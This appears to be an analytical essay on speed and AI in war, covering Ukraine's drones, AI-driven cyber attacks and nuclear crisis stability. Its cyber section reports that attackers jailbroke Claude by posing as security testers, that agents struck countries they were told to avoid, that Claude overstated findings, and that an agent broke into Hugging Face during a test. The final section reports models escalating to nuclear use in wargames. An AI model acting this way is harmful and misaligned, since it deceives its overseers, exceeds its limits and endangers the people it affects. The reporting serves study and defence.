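Delta, Ukraine's main battle-management system, combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals, soldiers' reports and data from microphones that listen for engines on one shared map. Volunteers and military technologists began the work behind it in 2014, and the defence ministry made it mandatory for all units in August 2025. Zagorodnyuk says such systems can cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it to minutes, and sometimes seconds. A shared map doesn't require AI, and much of this gain presumably comes from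 connecting people who used to work separately. Kostiuk and colleagues think AI is most useful for filtering the feeds, so that commanders can act on processed information.

AI guidance also changes which countermeasures work. Stronger jamming can't stop a drone that no longer needs a signal, so the defender has to shoot it down, catch it in a net or hide from it. That usually takes new equipment, which may be one reason Russia expected the Hornet to remain a problem for so long. Disguised vehicles can still fool the guidance system, but Ukraine may be able to fix that by updating the software, without replacing the drone.

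### Workshops and factories

Ukraine's speed depends on having the people who build drones close to those who fly them. In most units, according to Zagorodnyuk, drone operators help to modify their own equipment. Units keep repair shops and stocks of parts, and some run small research teams. Successful changes spread to other units through messaging apps and personal contacts. The best firms are in constant touch with their users and alter designs as complaints arrive. The usual military sequence of written requirements, tender, development, testing and production would take too long. Air Force Times' *A drone ‘war is more silent and more deadly’* notes that the Pentagon boasted of cutting its own time from concept to development to 18 months.

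In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. The centre calls this an increase of 900 percent, but output rose 900-fold.

Units can also choose some of their equipment themselves. Under a government scheme called ePoints, they upload video of their hits, earn points for each one that officials confirm, and spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online marketplace, Brave1. This sends more orders to firms whose drones hit their targets, without waiting for a ministry to compare them. The government can also direct units towards the targets it considers most important by changing the points for each type. However, the scheme favours results that show up well on video, such as a burning truck, and units may earn no points for using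 a drone to keep an enemy company in its trench all week.

With hundreds of firms and workshops making weapons, finding a good design is easier than equipping every unit with it. Parts differ between models, soldiers need separate training for each one, and a useful change may never reach brigades elsewhere on the front.

Russia's strength, by contrast, is that the state chooses a design and orders it in very large numbers. Russia first used Iranian-designed Shahed drones in late 2022 and later mass-produced its own versions. According to Zagorodnyuk, it was recently launching almost 1,000 in a night. Valentyn Badrak, who directs a Ukrainian defence research centre, argues in razomua.media's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away* that Russia competes by copying and scaling, and has a bigger industry to do it with. By his account, Ukraine's advantage in longer-range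 drones had begun shrinking rapidly by the middle of 2026.

Russia has had more trouble scaling up its force of skilled drone pilots than its drone production. In early 2025 its elite drone unit, Rubikon, learned how to attack Ukrainian supply vehicles well behind the front, and Russian commanders planned their advances around these attacks. By August 2025 at the latest, Ukraine had made killing Rubikon's operators a priority. Rubikon also had to expand quickly, which probably lowered the quality of its recruits and training, according to the Institute for the Study of War. By early 2026 the unit was much less effective.

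### Fast adaptation and a slow front

All this activity has moved the front very little. The Institute for the Study of War estimates Russia's gains from evidence such as geolocated video, and its October figures appear in Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026).

| Period | Average Russian gain per day |
|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | 9.8 sq km |
| All of 2025 | 13.2 sq km |
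| January to April 2026 | 2.9 sq km |
| October 2026 | −0.9 sq km |

The figures for 2026 leave out places that Russian soldiers had entered but didn't control. The direction clearly changed, but the areas are tiny. In all of 2025, Russia took about 0.8 percent of Ukraine. At October's pace, Ukraine would need more than 300 years to recover the roughly one-fifth of its territory that Russia occupies.

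Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in the 2023 Foreign Affairs article "Back in the Trenches" that how armies use technology often affects the outcome more than changes in the technology do, according to a summary by his institute, the Saltzman Institute. By this account, both sides in Ukraine had adapted in ways that greatly reduced the net effect of new equipment. Even with modern equipment, the results looked more like those of the world wars than like a revolution in warfare. Biddle concluded that armies should keep adapting gradually and not rebuild themselves around drones.

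This is the case of equal response times in the model. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) reached a similar conclusion, that drones had given neither side a decisive edge, partly because both were innovating so fast. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) argue that drones do so well in Ukraine because Russia failed to control the air or to coordinate tanks, infantry and artillery. They think a better army would overrun or bomb the drone pilots. In 2025, they had argued that drones were at the forefront of a military revolution.

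Zagorodnyuk draws the opposite conclusion from the same slow front. He defines a revolution as a change that makes the main established methods of fighting unreliable, and he thinks this has happened to large armoured attacks, because drones spot troops gathering and hit them before they reach the enemy. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* agrees that vehicles can hardly move within 15 kilometres of the front. On this view, the lack of movement is a result of the drones. This is a fair answer to the claim that drones changed little, but a weaker one to Biddle, because machine guns and artillery also stopped armies from moving in the First World War until they learned new ways to attack.

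Speed can still matter a great deal even if the two sides' adaptations cancel out, because a side that stopped adapting would soon be flying drones the enemy could jam. The best evidence comes from periods when one side fell behind. Russia gained ground faster in late 2025, while Ukrainian drones couldn't see through fog. In February 2026 Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days, which the Council on Foreign Relations attributes largely to the increased scale of Ukraine's drone operations. Russia's loss of access to the Starlink satellite network on 1 February also helped, though the attacks had begun by 29 January.

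Territory is also an incomplete measure of the strategic balance. Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October 2026, the highest monthly total of the war. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said earlier in the year that Russia was losing about 35,000 soldiers a month and recruiting 27,000, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Ukraine’s New Air Power Paradigm*. These figures come from Ukraine and one of its supporters, so they may overstate Russia's losses. If they are roughly right, Russia is losing some of its ability to continue the war, and a map of the front would show this only later.

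It is harder to say how much of Ukraine's recovery came from better drones, let alone from AI. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits drones with part of the improvement, but says "much more" of it came from combining them with infantry, artillery and other tools. The Institute for the Study of War lists several causes, including better planning, a new corps structure, Delta, and a campaign against Russian air defences that began in late 2025. These accounts support Biddle's point that methods matter more than equipment. Russia still hadn't regained its earlier pace by late autumn, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that the two sides' efforts always cancel out.

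A technical advantage also has to last long enough to use. Russia needed 22 months to take Pokrovsk, while many technical advantages in this war last two or three months, which is enough to win a few villages or disrupt one offensive. The Russian blogger predicted that the Hornet would give Ukraine a lead of six to 12 months, which would be enough time to plan and carry out a campaign. That lead would end between November 2026 and May 2027. Jomini of the West (2026) reports in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* that in the last week of November Russia had its sixth net loss of territory in a row, though the smallest of the six, and that Ukraine gained nothing. If Russia starts to advance again once it can stop the Hornet, Biddle's account will look stronger. If Russia can stop the Hornet but keeps losing ground, the cause is probably Russia's losses or Ukraine's better methods more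 than any one drone.

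## Attack and defence in computer networks

Someone who writes a program to exploit a software flaw can copy it for free and use it on thousands of machines, whereas a Ukrainian workshop that invents a better drone still needs a factory to build it and trucks to take it to the front. According to GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, on 1 September 2026 an attacker directing hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

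Cyber operations face fewer physical limits than any other operations discussed so far, but several things still slow them down. An attacker needs access, such as a machine that answers requests from the internet or an employee who will read out a password over the phone. Attackers also have to test their exploits, because many of those written by models don't work. Defenders have to test their fixes, since a hasty one could shut down a hospital's records system. They then have to install the fixes on every affected machine, including any they have forgotten about. People on both sides also still approve some of the riskier steps.

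### Two clocks

Two periods begin when somebody discovers a flaw in software. The first ends when an attacker uses the flaw, and the second when everyone running the software has installed the repair, or patch. An organisation is exposed from the time an attacker first uses the flaw until the organisation installs the patch. Discoveries are often secret, so researchers usually measure from the date the flaw becomes public or the patch comes out.

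Attackers have become much quicker. Rapid7, a security company, tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began to use between July and September 2026. The average gap between publication and attack was three days, and 71 percent of the exploitation began within a week, according to *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (Help Net Security) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, put the average at 63 days in 2018. Mandiant's latest estimate, published by Google Cloud, is minus seven days. The average is negative because attackers used some flaws before a patch existed, but they may not have done so with most of them. For example, if attackers used three flaws three days after the patch and a fourth 37 days before it, the average would be minus seven days.

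Defenders have become slower at patching flaws. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before, CyberScoop reports. They had fully patched only 26 percent of the critical flaws in a US government catalogue of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38 percent. The rating agency Moody's found longer delays in data collected in February 2026, with a median of 87 days for flaws under attack and 107 for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*).

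A rough comparison of Rapid7's average with Verizon's median suggests that a typical organisation is exposed for about 40 days. This would rise to nearly 43 days if attackers became ten times faster and needed only seven hours, but fall to 18.5 if defenders patched twice as fast. A typical organisation's exposure therefore depends far more on how fast it patches than on any further speed-up by attackers. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers also attribute the recent rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI, though they expect new models to make it worse.

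Fast patching doesn't help when attackers exploit a flaw before a fix exists. Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers use before the vendor knows of them) in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). In October, news of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use, leaked early. Attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix was released, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter. Hundreds of supposed exploits followed within days, but Otto notes that most didn't work.

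Even a vague leak can be enough for AI agents to find an unpublished software flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what one such flaw was about. His own agents found it before the public patch was available. Open-source projects often keep a flaw secret among a few developers while they repair it, and this becomes much harder if a rumour is enough for others to find the flaw.

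### Campaigns run by AI

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) says that the group got Claude to cooperate by posing as security testers. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in "a handful" of cases.

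Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for flaws to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If each intrusion took two hours of machine time and five minutes of human time, one person could run 24 at once. However, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

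Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. One sceptic quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* wondered why models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. Anthropic inferred the share of the work done by AI from the volume and pattern of requests, but published neither the data nor the technical traces that would let other firms check it. Counting requests also makes the human part look small, because choosing a target is one decision, while scanning it may take thousands of requests.

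*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 177 attacks involving AI from January to mid-November 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI carried out some of the attack in 79 of the 177, or 45 percent, up from 16 percent in 2025. The database draws on published reports, so part of the rise may come from security firms looking harder for such attacks.

The September campaign that opened this section is among the best documented. The attacker targeted PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. The company released its patch on 27 August. Four days later the attacker started from an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim in just under four hours. GreyNoise identified 395 victims in 48 countries. It saw the attacker take full control of a network in only 12 cases, but this isn't a success rate, because the attacker had not followed up on every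 break-in. Those takeovers took between five and 144 minutes. The attacker left some networks untouched for days in between.

In SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*, GreyNoise says that the overwhelming majority of tasks were autonomous. The agents also broke into organisations in several of the 28 countries that the attacker had told them to avoid. A government trying to keep a dispute limited would care about such a mistake, even if a criminal might not care much.

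In November Google described what it believes is the first hacking attack to run from start to finish without a person. The system watched for changes in widely used software, worked out which flaw each repair revealed, wrote an exploit and ran it. It left obvious traces because its makers had given up stealth for speed. In another 2026 campaign, according to the research group Unit 42, AI surveyed targets and started attacks by itself, but people caused the confirmed damage manually.

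Only 8 percent of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter involved operational use of AI. Christiaan Beek, a vice president at the company, told Pogorelec that AI has caused an explosion in the discovery of flaws but not in their exploitation. The database doesn't contradict this, because it lists only attacks involving AI and can't show what share of all attacks they make up.

### What the best models can do

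The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models could do for an attacker. One of its measures is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The usual rate is 50 percent, but AISI focuses on a stricter 80 percent. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold per year. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better still, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. They completed nearly all the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure them well.

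AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

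Zero Energy is the hardest of these, with stronger security and no route that the designers planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Thesis9 also lists reasons not to equate the range with a real company. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The lack of a security team matters most for speed. A model may finish quickly on an unguarded range by trying everything at once, but the noise could expose it within minutes on a guarded network.

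Attackers don't need the newest model. The PaperCut attacker used one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and models whose weights anyone can download are catching up with closed ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that an open model whose weights came out in November matched a closed model from June on three new ranges. That five-month gap fits AISI's July estimate that open models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

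### Finding and repairing flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to test their own software, and they have the source code and permission to do so. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google discovered it first and may have prevented this. In July, an OpenAI agent undergoing a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*).

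Developers can also hold back a model or let defenders use it first. Anthropic delayed the rollout of Mythos in April because it feared misuse, according to a Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. The companies that build such models had these capabilities before most governments did, and even AISI depends on developers for early access.

If AISI's estimate of the gap holds, restricting a model gives defenders four to seven months, or about 120 to 210 days, before people can download something similar. This is longer than the 87 days it took for half of the exploited flaws in Moody's data to be patched. A head start could therefore help defenders a lot if they find the flaws and write the patches early in that period.

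Defenders may not be able to fix flaws in time, because finding them is no longer the slow step. Microsoft broke its record for security updates three months in a row in 2026. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that the supply of reported flaws is growing while the capacity to repair them stays flat, and that some programmes for reporting flaws have closed because they were overloaded. A faster supply of cases likewise only lengthened the queue for the legal officer reviewing targets. AI that writes and tests patches would reduce developers' work, but each organisation would still have to install the patches.

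It would be better not to have the flaws at all. In formal verification, a programmer writes a mathematical proof that software has some property, and another program checks the proof. This used to take a huge amount of work. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now automate the hardest and slowest parts, which would make formal verification practical on a much larger scale.

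If so, Galois suggests, security may no longer depend on racing to patch flaws. That is plausible for some kinds of flaw, but a proof covers only the property it states. A proof that no input up to a set size can crash a program with a memory error doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that old languages such as COBOL may lack the necessary tools, and that people may not adopt verified code once it exists. Proofs also can't stop an employee from giving away a password. Voice phishing, in which a caller tricks someone into helping, was the most common way into cloud systems in Mandiant's latest data, at 23 percent.

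### Who gains from the speed

An organisation that installed urgent patches within two days was safe from the PaperCut campaign, and would have patched before the average attacker in Rapid7's figures struck. Such organisations have the most to lose if attackers get faster still, because an exploit that arrives seven hours after publication would reach them before they had patched. They would then have to rely on other defences, such as keeping machines off the internet and limiting what an intruder can reach from any one machine. Such defences still work against AI, and in the PaperCut campaign an ordinary web firewall stopped at least one attack.

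Even before AI, an organisation that took three months to patch was exposed for most of that time. It was protected because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI removes much of this protection by letting attackers attack more targets in the same time, and Moody's expects smaller companies to become worth attacking as the cost of an attack falls. For now, speed favours attackers against organisations that patch slowly, even if it doesn't favour them against well-run ones.

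Speed is less useful to spies than to criminals. An intruder who wants to read a ministry's email for two years gains little by breaking in within five minutes, and could be shut out if the haste sets off an alarm. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) found that the median time intruders spent inside networks before detection had risen, partly because espionage groups were choosing stealthy, long-term access. Speed may therefore change contests between states less than the number of criminal break-ins suggests.

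In the longer term, the advantage could move to defenders. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects a dangerous transition, after which code will be harder to exploit than ever because developers will have built AI checks into their work. This is plausible for new software and for large vendors that update their customers' machines automatically. It is much less plausible for a water company running a twenty-year-old control program whose maker has gone out of business, because nobody is left to write the patch.

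## How shorter decision times affect crises

Speed can matter in a crisis even if it gives neither side a lasting advantage, because it may push both into a war that neither wanted. A company that loses its network in five minutes usually has weeks to rebuild it from backups, but a government that launches nuclear missiles just as quickly can't call them back. The risk of such a war depends largely on crisis stability, which is high when neither side would gain by striking first.

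### The time left to decide

A leader who wants to respond to an attack before it arrives has this long to think:

Time left to decide = warning time − (time to detect + assess + transmit + execute)

Warning time runs from an attack's launch to its arrival. In that time, sensors must detect the launch, and staff must assess whether it is real, reach the leader, and send any order back to the forces, who must carry it out. The figures below are invented, although a missile does take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States.

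| Situation (all times in minutes) | Warning | Detect | Assess | Transmit | Execute | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Software speeds up assessment | 30 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| The opponent also fields a faster missile | 20 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| The opponent also bases it closer | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −2 |

The software gives the leader six more minutes, but the opponent's faster missile takes away ten. In the last case, even instant assessment would leave no time to decide. The leader would have to let someone else decide, fire before knowing whether the attack was real, or wait to see whether a missile landed.

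In the race between drones and jammers in Ukraine, both sides could double their speed without either gaining on the other. A crisis is different because people need a certain number of minutes to question a report or call the other side. If every time in the first row halved, the leader would have five minutes instead of ten.

An opponent's faster decision cycle, like a faster missile, leaves a country less time to respond. Suppose a country hides its missile launchers in a forest, and the enemy needs a day to find and hit one. If AI cuts this to an hour, the country has only an hour to decide whether to move the launcher, fire it or risk losing it.

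However, the deadline applies only to forces that might not survive the attack. A government whose missile submarines are safe at sea can wait until it knows what happened and decide the next day. For this reason Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, urges the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

### The fear of being struck first

Leaders may also consider attacking before any warning arrives. Let F be the damage a country expects if it strikes first, S the damage if the other side does, and p the probability that the other side will strike if the country waits. Assume that otherwise there is no war. Striking first then reduces the expected damage only if

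F < p × S, or p > F/S

Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if the other side struck first, and 80 if it struck first itself. A leader who cared only about that damage would have to be more than 80 percent sure that an attack was coming before striking. If AI then helped find enough of the other side's missiles for a first strike to destroy most of them, the damage from striking first might fall to 30, and a suspicion of just over 30 percent would be enough. The other side can make the same calculation, which gives each a further reason to suspect the other. Thomas Schelling, an economist and influential nuclear strategist, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. With more time, either side might discover that its suspicion was wrong.

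The same fear can lead both sides to hand decisions to machines, even though both might have preferred to keep their officers in charge. For example, two warships may face each other, each with an officer who needs a minute to authorise fire. If one navy lets software fire within a second, the other could lose its ship before its officer has finished reading the alarm. The second navy therefore has a reason to delegate too, and to do so first if it merely expects its rival to delegate.

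The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in "When Speed Kills" (2019) that states' fear of losing to a faster opponent could make a crisis less stable, and that uncertainty about autonomous weapons would increase that fear. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it can't show whether a ship's guns are set to manual or automatic, so a cautious rival may assume they are on automatic.

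Some automation can reduce the pressure on leaders to act quickly. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system built by the Soviet Union. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker. A leader who trusted this system had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow even if the leadership died. A machine that launched on the warning itself would have the opposite effect. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster weapons might force the United States to develop its own automated response using AI.

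### Flash crashes and flash wars

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, warned of a "flash war," in which two countries' autonomous systems react to each other in ways neither country planned and the fighting escalates before people can intervene. For example, a patrol drone might mistake an opposing drone's sharp turn for an attack and fire. The other side's drones would fire back, and nearby missile batteries would treat the exchange as the start of a battle. This could happen even if each system followed its instructions correctly. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash wars among the main risks that critics expect from military AI.

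Scharre took the name from the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading wiped out around a trillion dollars of value within minutes. According to the official American report, one fund had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its pace to trading volume and ignored the price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The exchange in Chicago then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

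Financial markets also show how a race for speed can leave the competitors no better off. In "The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two securities that follow the same index of 500 American companies, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moves before the other, the first trader to notice can buy the cheaper security and sell the more expensive one. The median opportunity to do this lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and seven in 2011, but the typical profit from each hardly changed. Meanwhile, one company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut three milliseconds from the round trip.

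Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with very frequent auctions, perhaps ten per second, so that being a millisecond faster would be worth almost nothing. An exchange can impose such a rule, or a five-second pause, on everyone who trades there, but no authority can impose one on two states in a crisis. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades of 6 May, whereas nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Trading programs interact thousands of times a day, so firms can constantly learn how those interactions work, while rival armed forces can test their systems only against their own guesses about the enemy's.

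The comparison with trading is too pessimistic about countries whose forces can survive an attack. The second trader to reach an opportunity gets nothing, but such a country doesn't need to act first. It can let a rival be faster without giving the rival a reason to attack. The comparison therefore fits ships, drones and air defences at close quarters better than it fits nuclear submarines.

### When the warning is wrong

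On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the warning was a computer error and did not pass it on as a real attack. Four years earlier, American warning screens had shown a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

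Better software would prevent some false alarms, but the rest would still be dangerous. If a warning system gives one false alarm a year and a real attack happens once in 10,000 years, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, about one in 1,000 is real, and a machine that launched automatically at every alarm would still be wrong about 999 times in 1,000. The odds of a real attack are higher in a crisis, but nobody knows by how much, and estimating this takes political judgement that a sensor can't supply.

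Software can also produce wrong political judgements. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly evidence that fitted their belief in American aggression. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets raised the readiness of their nuclear forces in response to a NATO exercise. A faster program given the same evidence could have reached the same conclusion. Automation bias adds to the danger, since an officer who trusts the system more than Petrov did might pass its warning on.

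### What people do in games and surveys

No two countries have fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, so researchers rely on games and surveys. The American research institute RAND ran a wargame about a conventional conflict in which both sides had AI and autonomous systems. In RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues report that the speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. They call the work exploratory, and one game can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is.

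In another series of wargames, Schneider and colleagues gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack the opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had this ability launched a nuclear attack. A leader who fears that hackers may soon cut the link to the missiles has less time to launch them, regardless of missile flight times.

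Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether giving a machine control over a nuclear launch makes a threat more persuasive. They compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who automates a launch does something similar by deliberately cutting the decision time to zero.

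In September 2023, researchers asked 800 British citizens to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone first read that President Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Half then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so, and that he would make the final decision. The rest read that a computer would launch automatically.

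The group facing the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment on about 1,060 people, without the sentences about who would make the final decision. People again found the automated threat more believable, but it no longer made them significantly more willing to back down.

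In October 2024 they put both versions to 117 British members of parliament, who answered differently. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 percent if Putin decided and 39.1 percent if the computer did, and they did not think an accident significantly more likely with the computer. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, or may have thought that backing down from one would be easier to explain to voters.

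If leaders reason like these MPs, automating a launch could give a government some advantage, which is worrying. But the evidence is thin. The effect on willingness to back down was clear in only two of the three samples, and one of those two had 117 people. Respondents also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis the opponent might not know this, and the government would then gain no advantage from automating.

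### Nuclear crises played by AI models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The three models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

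Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side with more territory would win. Most of these ended in a knockout, which a side won by gaining a large enough lead in territory, and half ended more than two turns before the deadline. The table leaves out games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
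|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on the battlefield, in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", so it used a nuclear weapon and won. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and didn't predict the change.

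Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns but left the models as long as before to consider each one, so the results don't show that models become more aggressive when they have less time to think. Under a deadline, a losing side ran out of chances to recover. The deadlines also came with different scenarios. In one, Payne told the models that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them, and varying how long the models could reason would test the effect of haste.

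The rules also rewarded escalation by generally giving territory each turn to the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the difference. A cautious side would therefore tend to lose, even if its caution would have been sensible in a real crisis. This may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

Accidents were one of the more realistic parts of the game. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, even a threat, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with something more extreme. Only that side knew the change was an accident. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately.

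Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games, which isn't surprising. If two sides each take ten nuclear-level actions, and each action carries a 10 percent risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent. The same calculation would apply to real forces if their accidents were independent. A force that makes risky moves twice as fast makes twice as many in a day, and its opponent has less time to work out which were mistakes.

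Accounts differ on what the study's best-known figure, 95 percent, measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies the figure to threats. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says models reached for "the nuclear trigger" that often. In Payne's paper, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Individual models used one in 64 to 86 percent of the games they played.

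Payne's study followed simpler experiments with models that are long obsolete. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate. Lamparth and colleagues found models more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. But RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes included stalemates and pauses. In Payne's tournament, by comparison, 86 percent of games ended in a knockout. Results this different may depend as much on the design of the game as on the models playing it.

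Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models, not about the people who would decide on a nuclear war. They think the models escalate partly because of their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mainly with threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Payne's results are still useful for choosing a model to advise a headquarters, since they show that a model that is restrained in one setting may not be in another.

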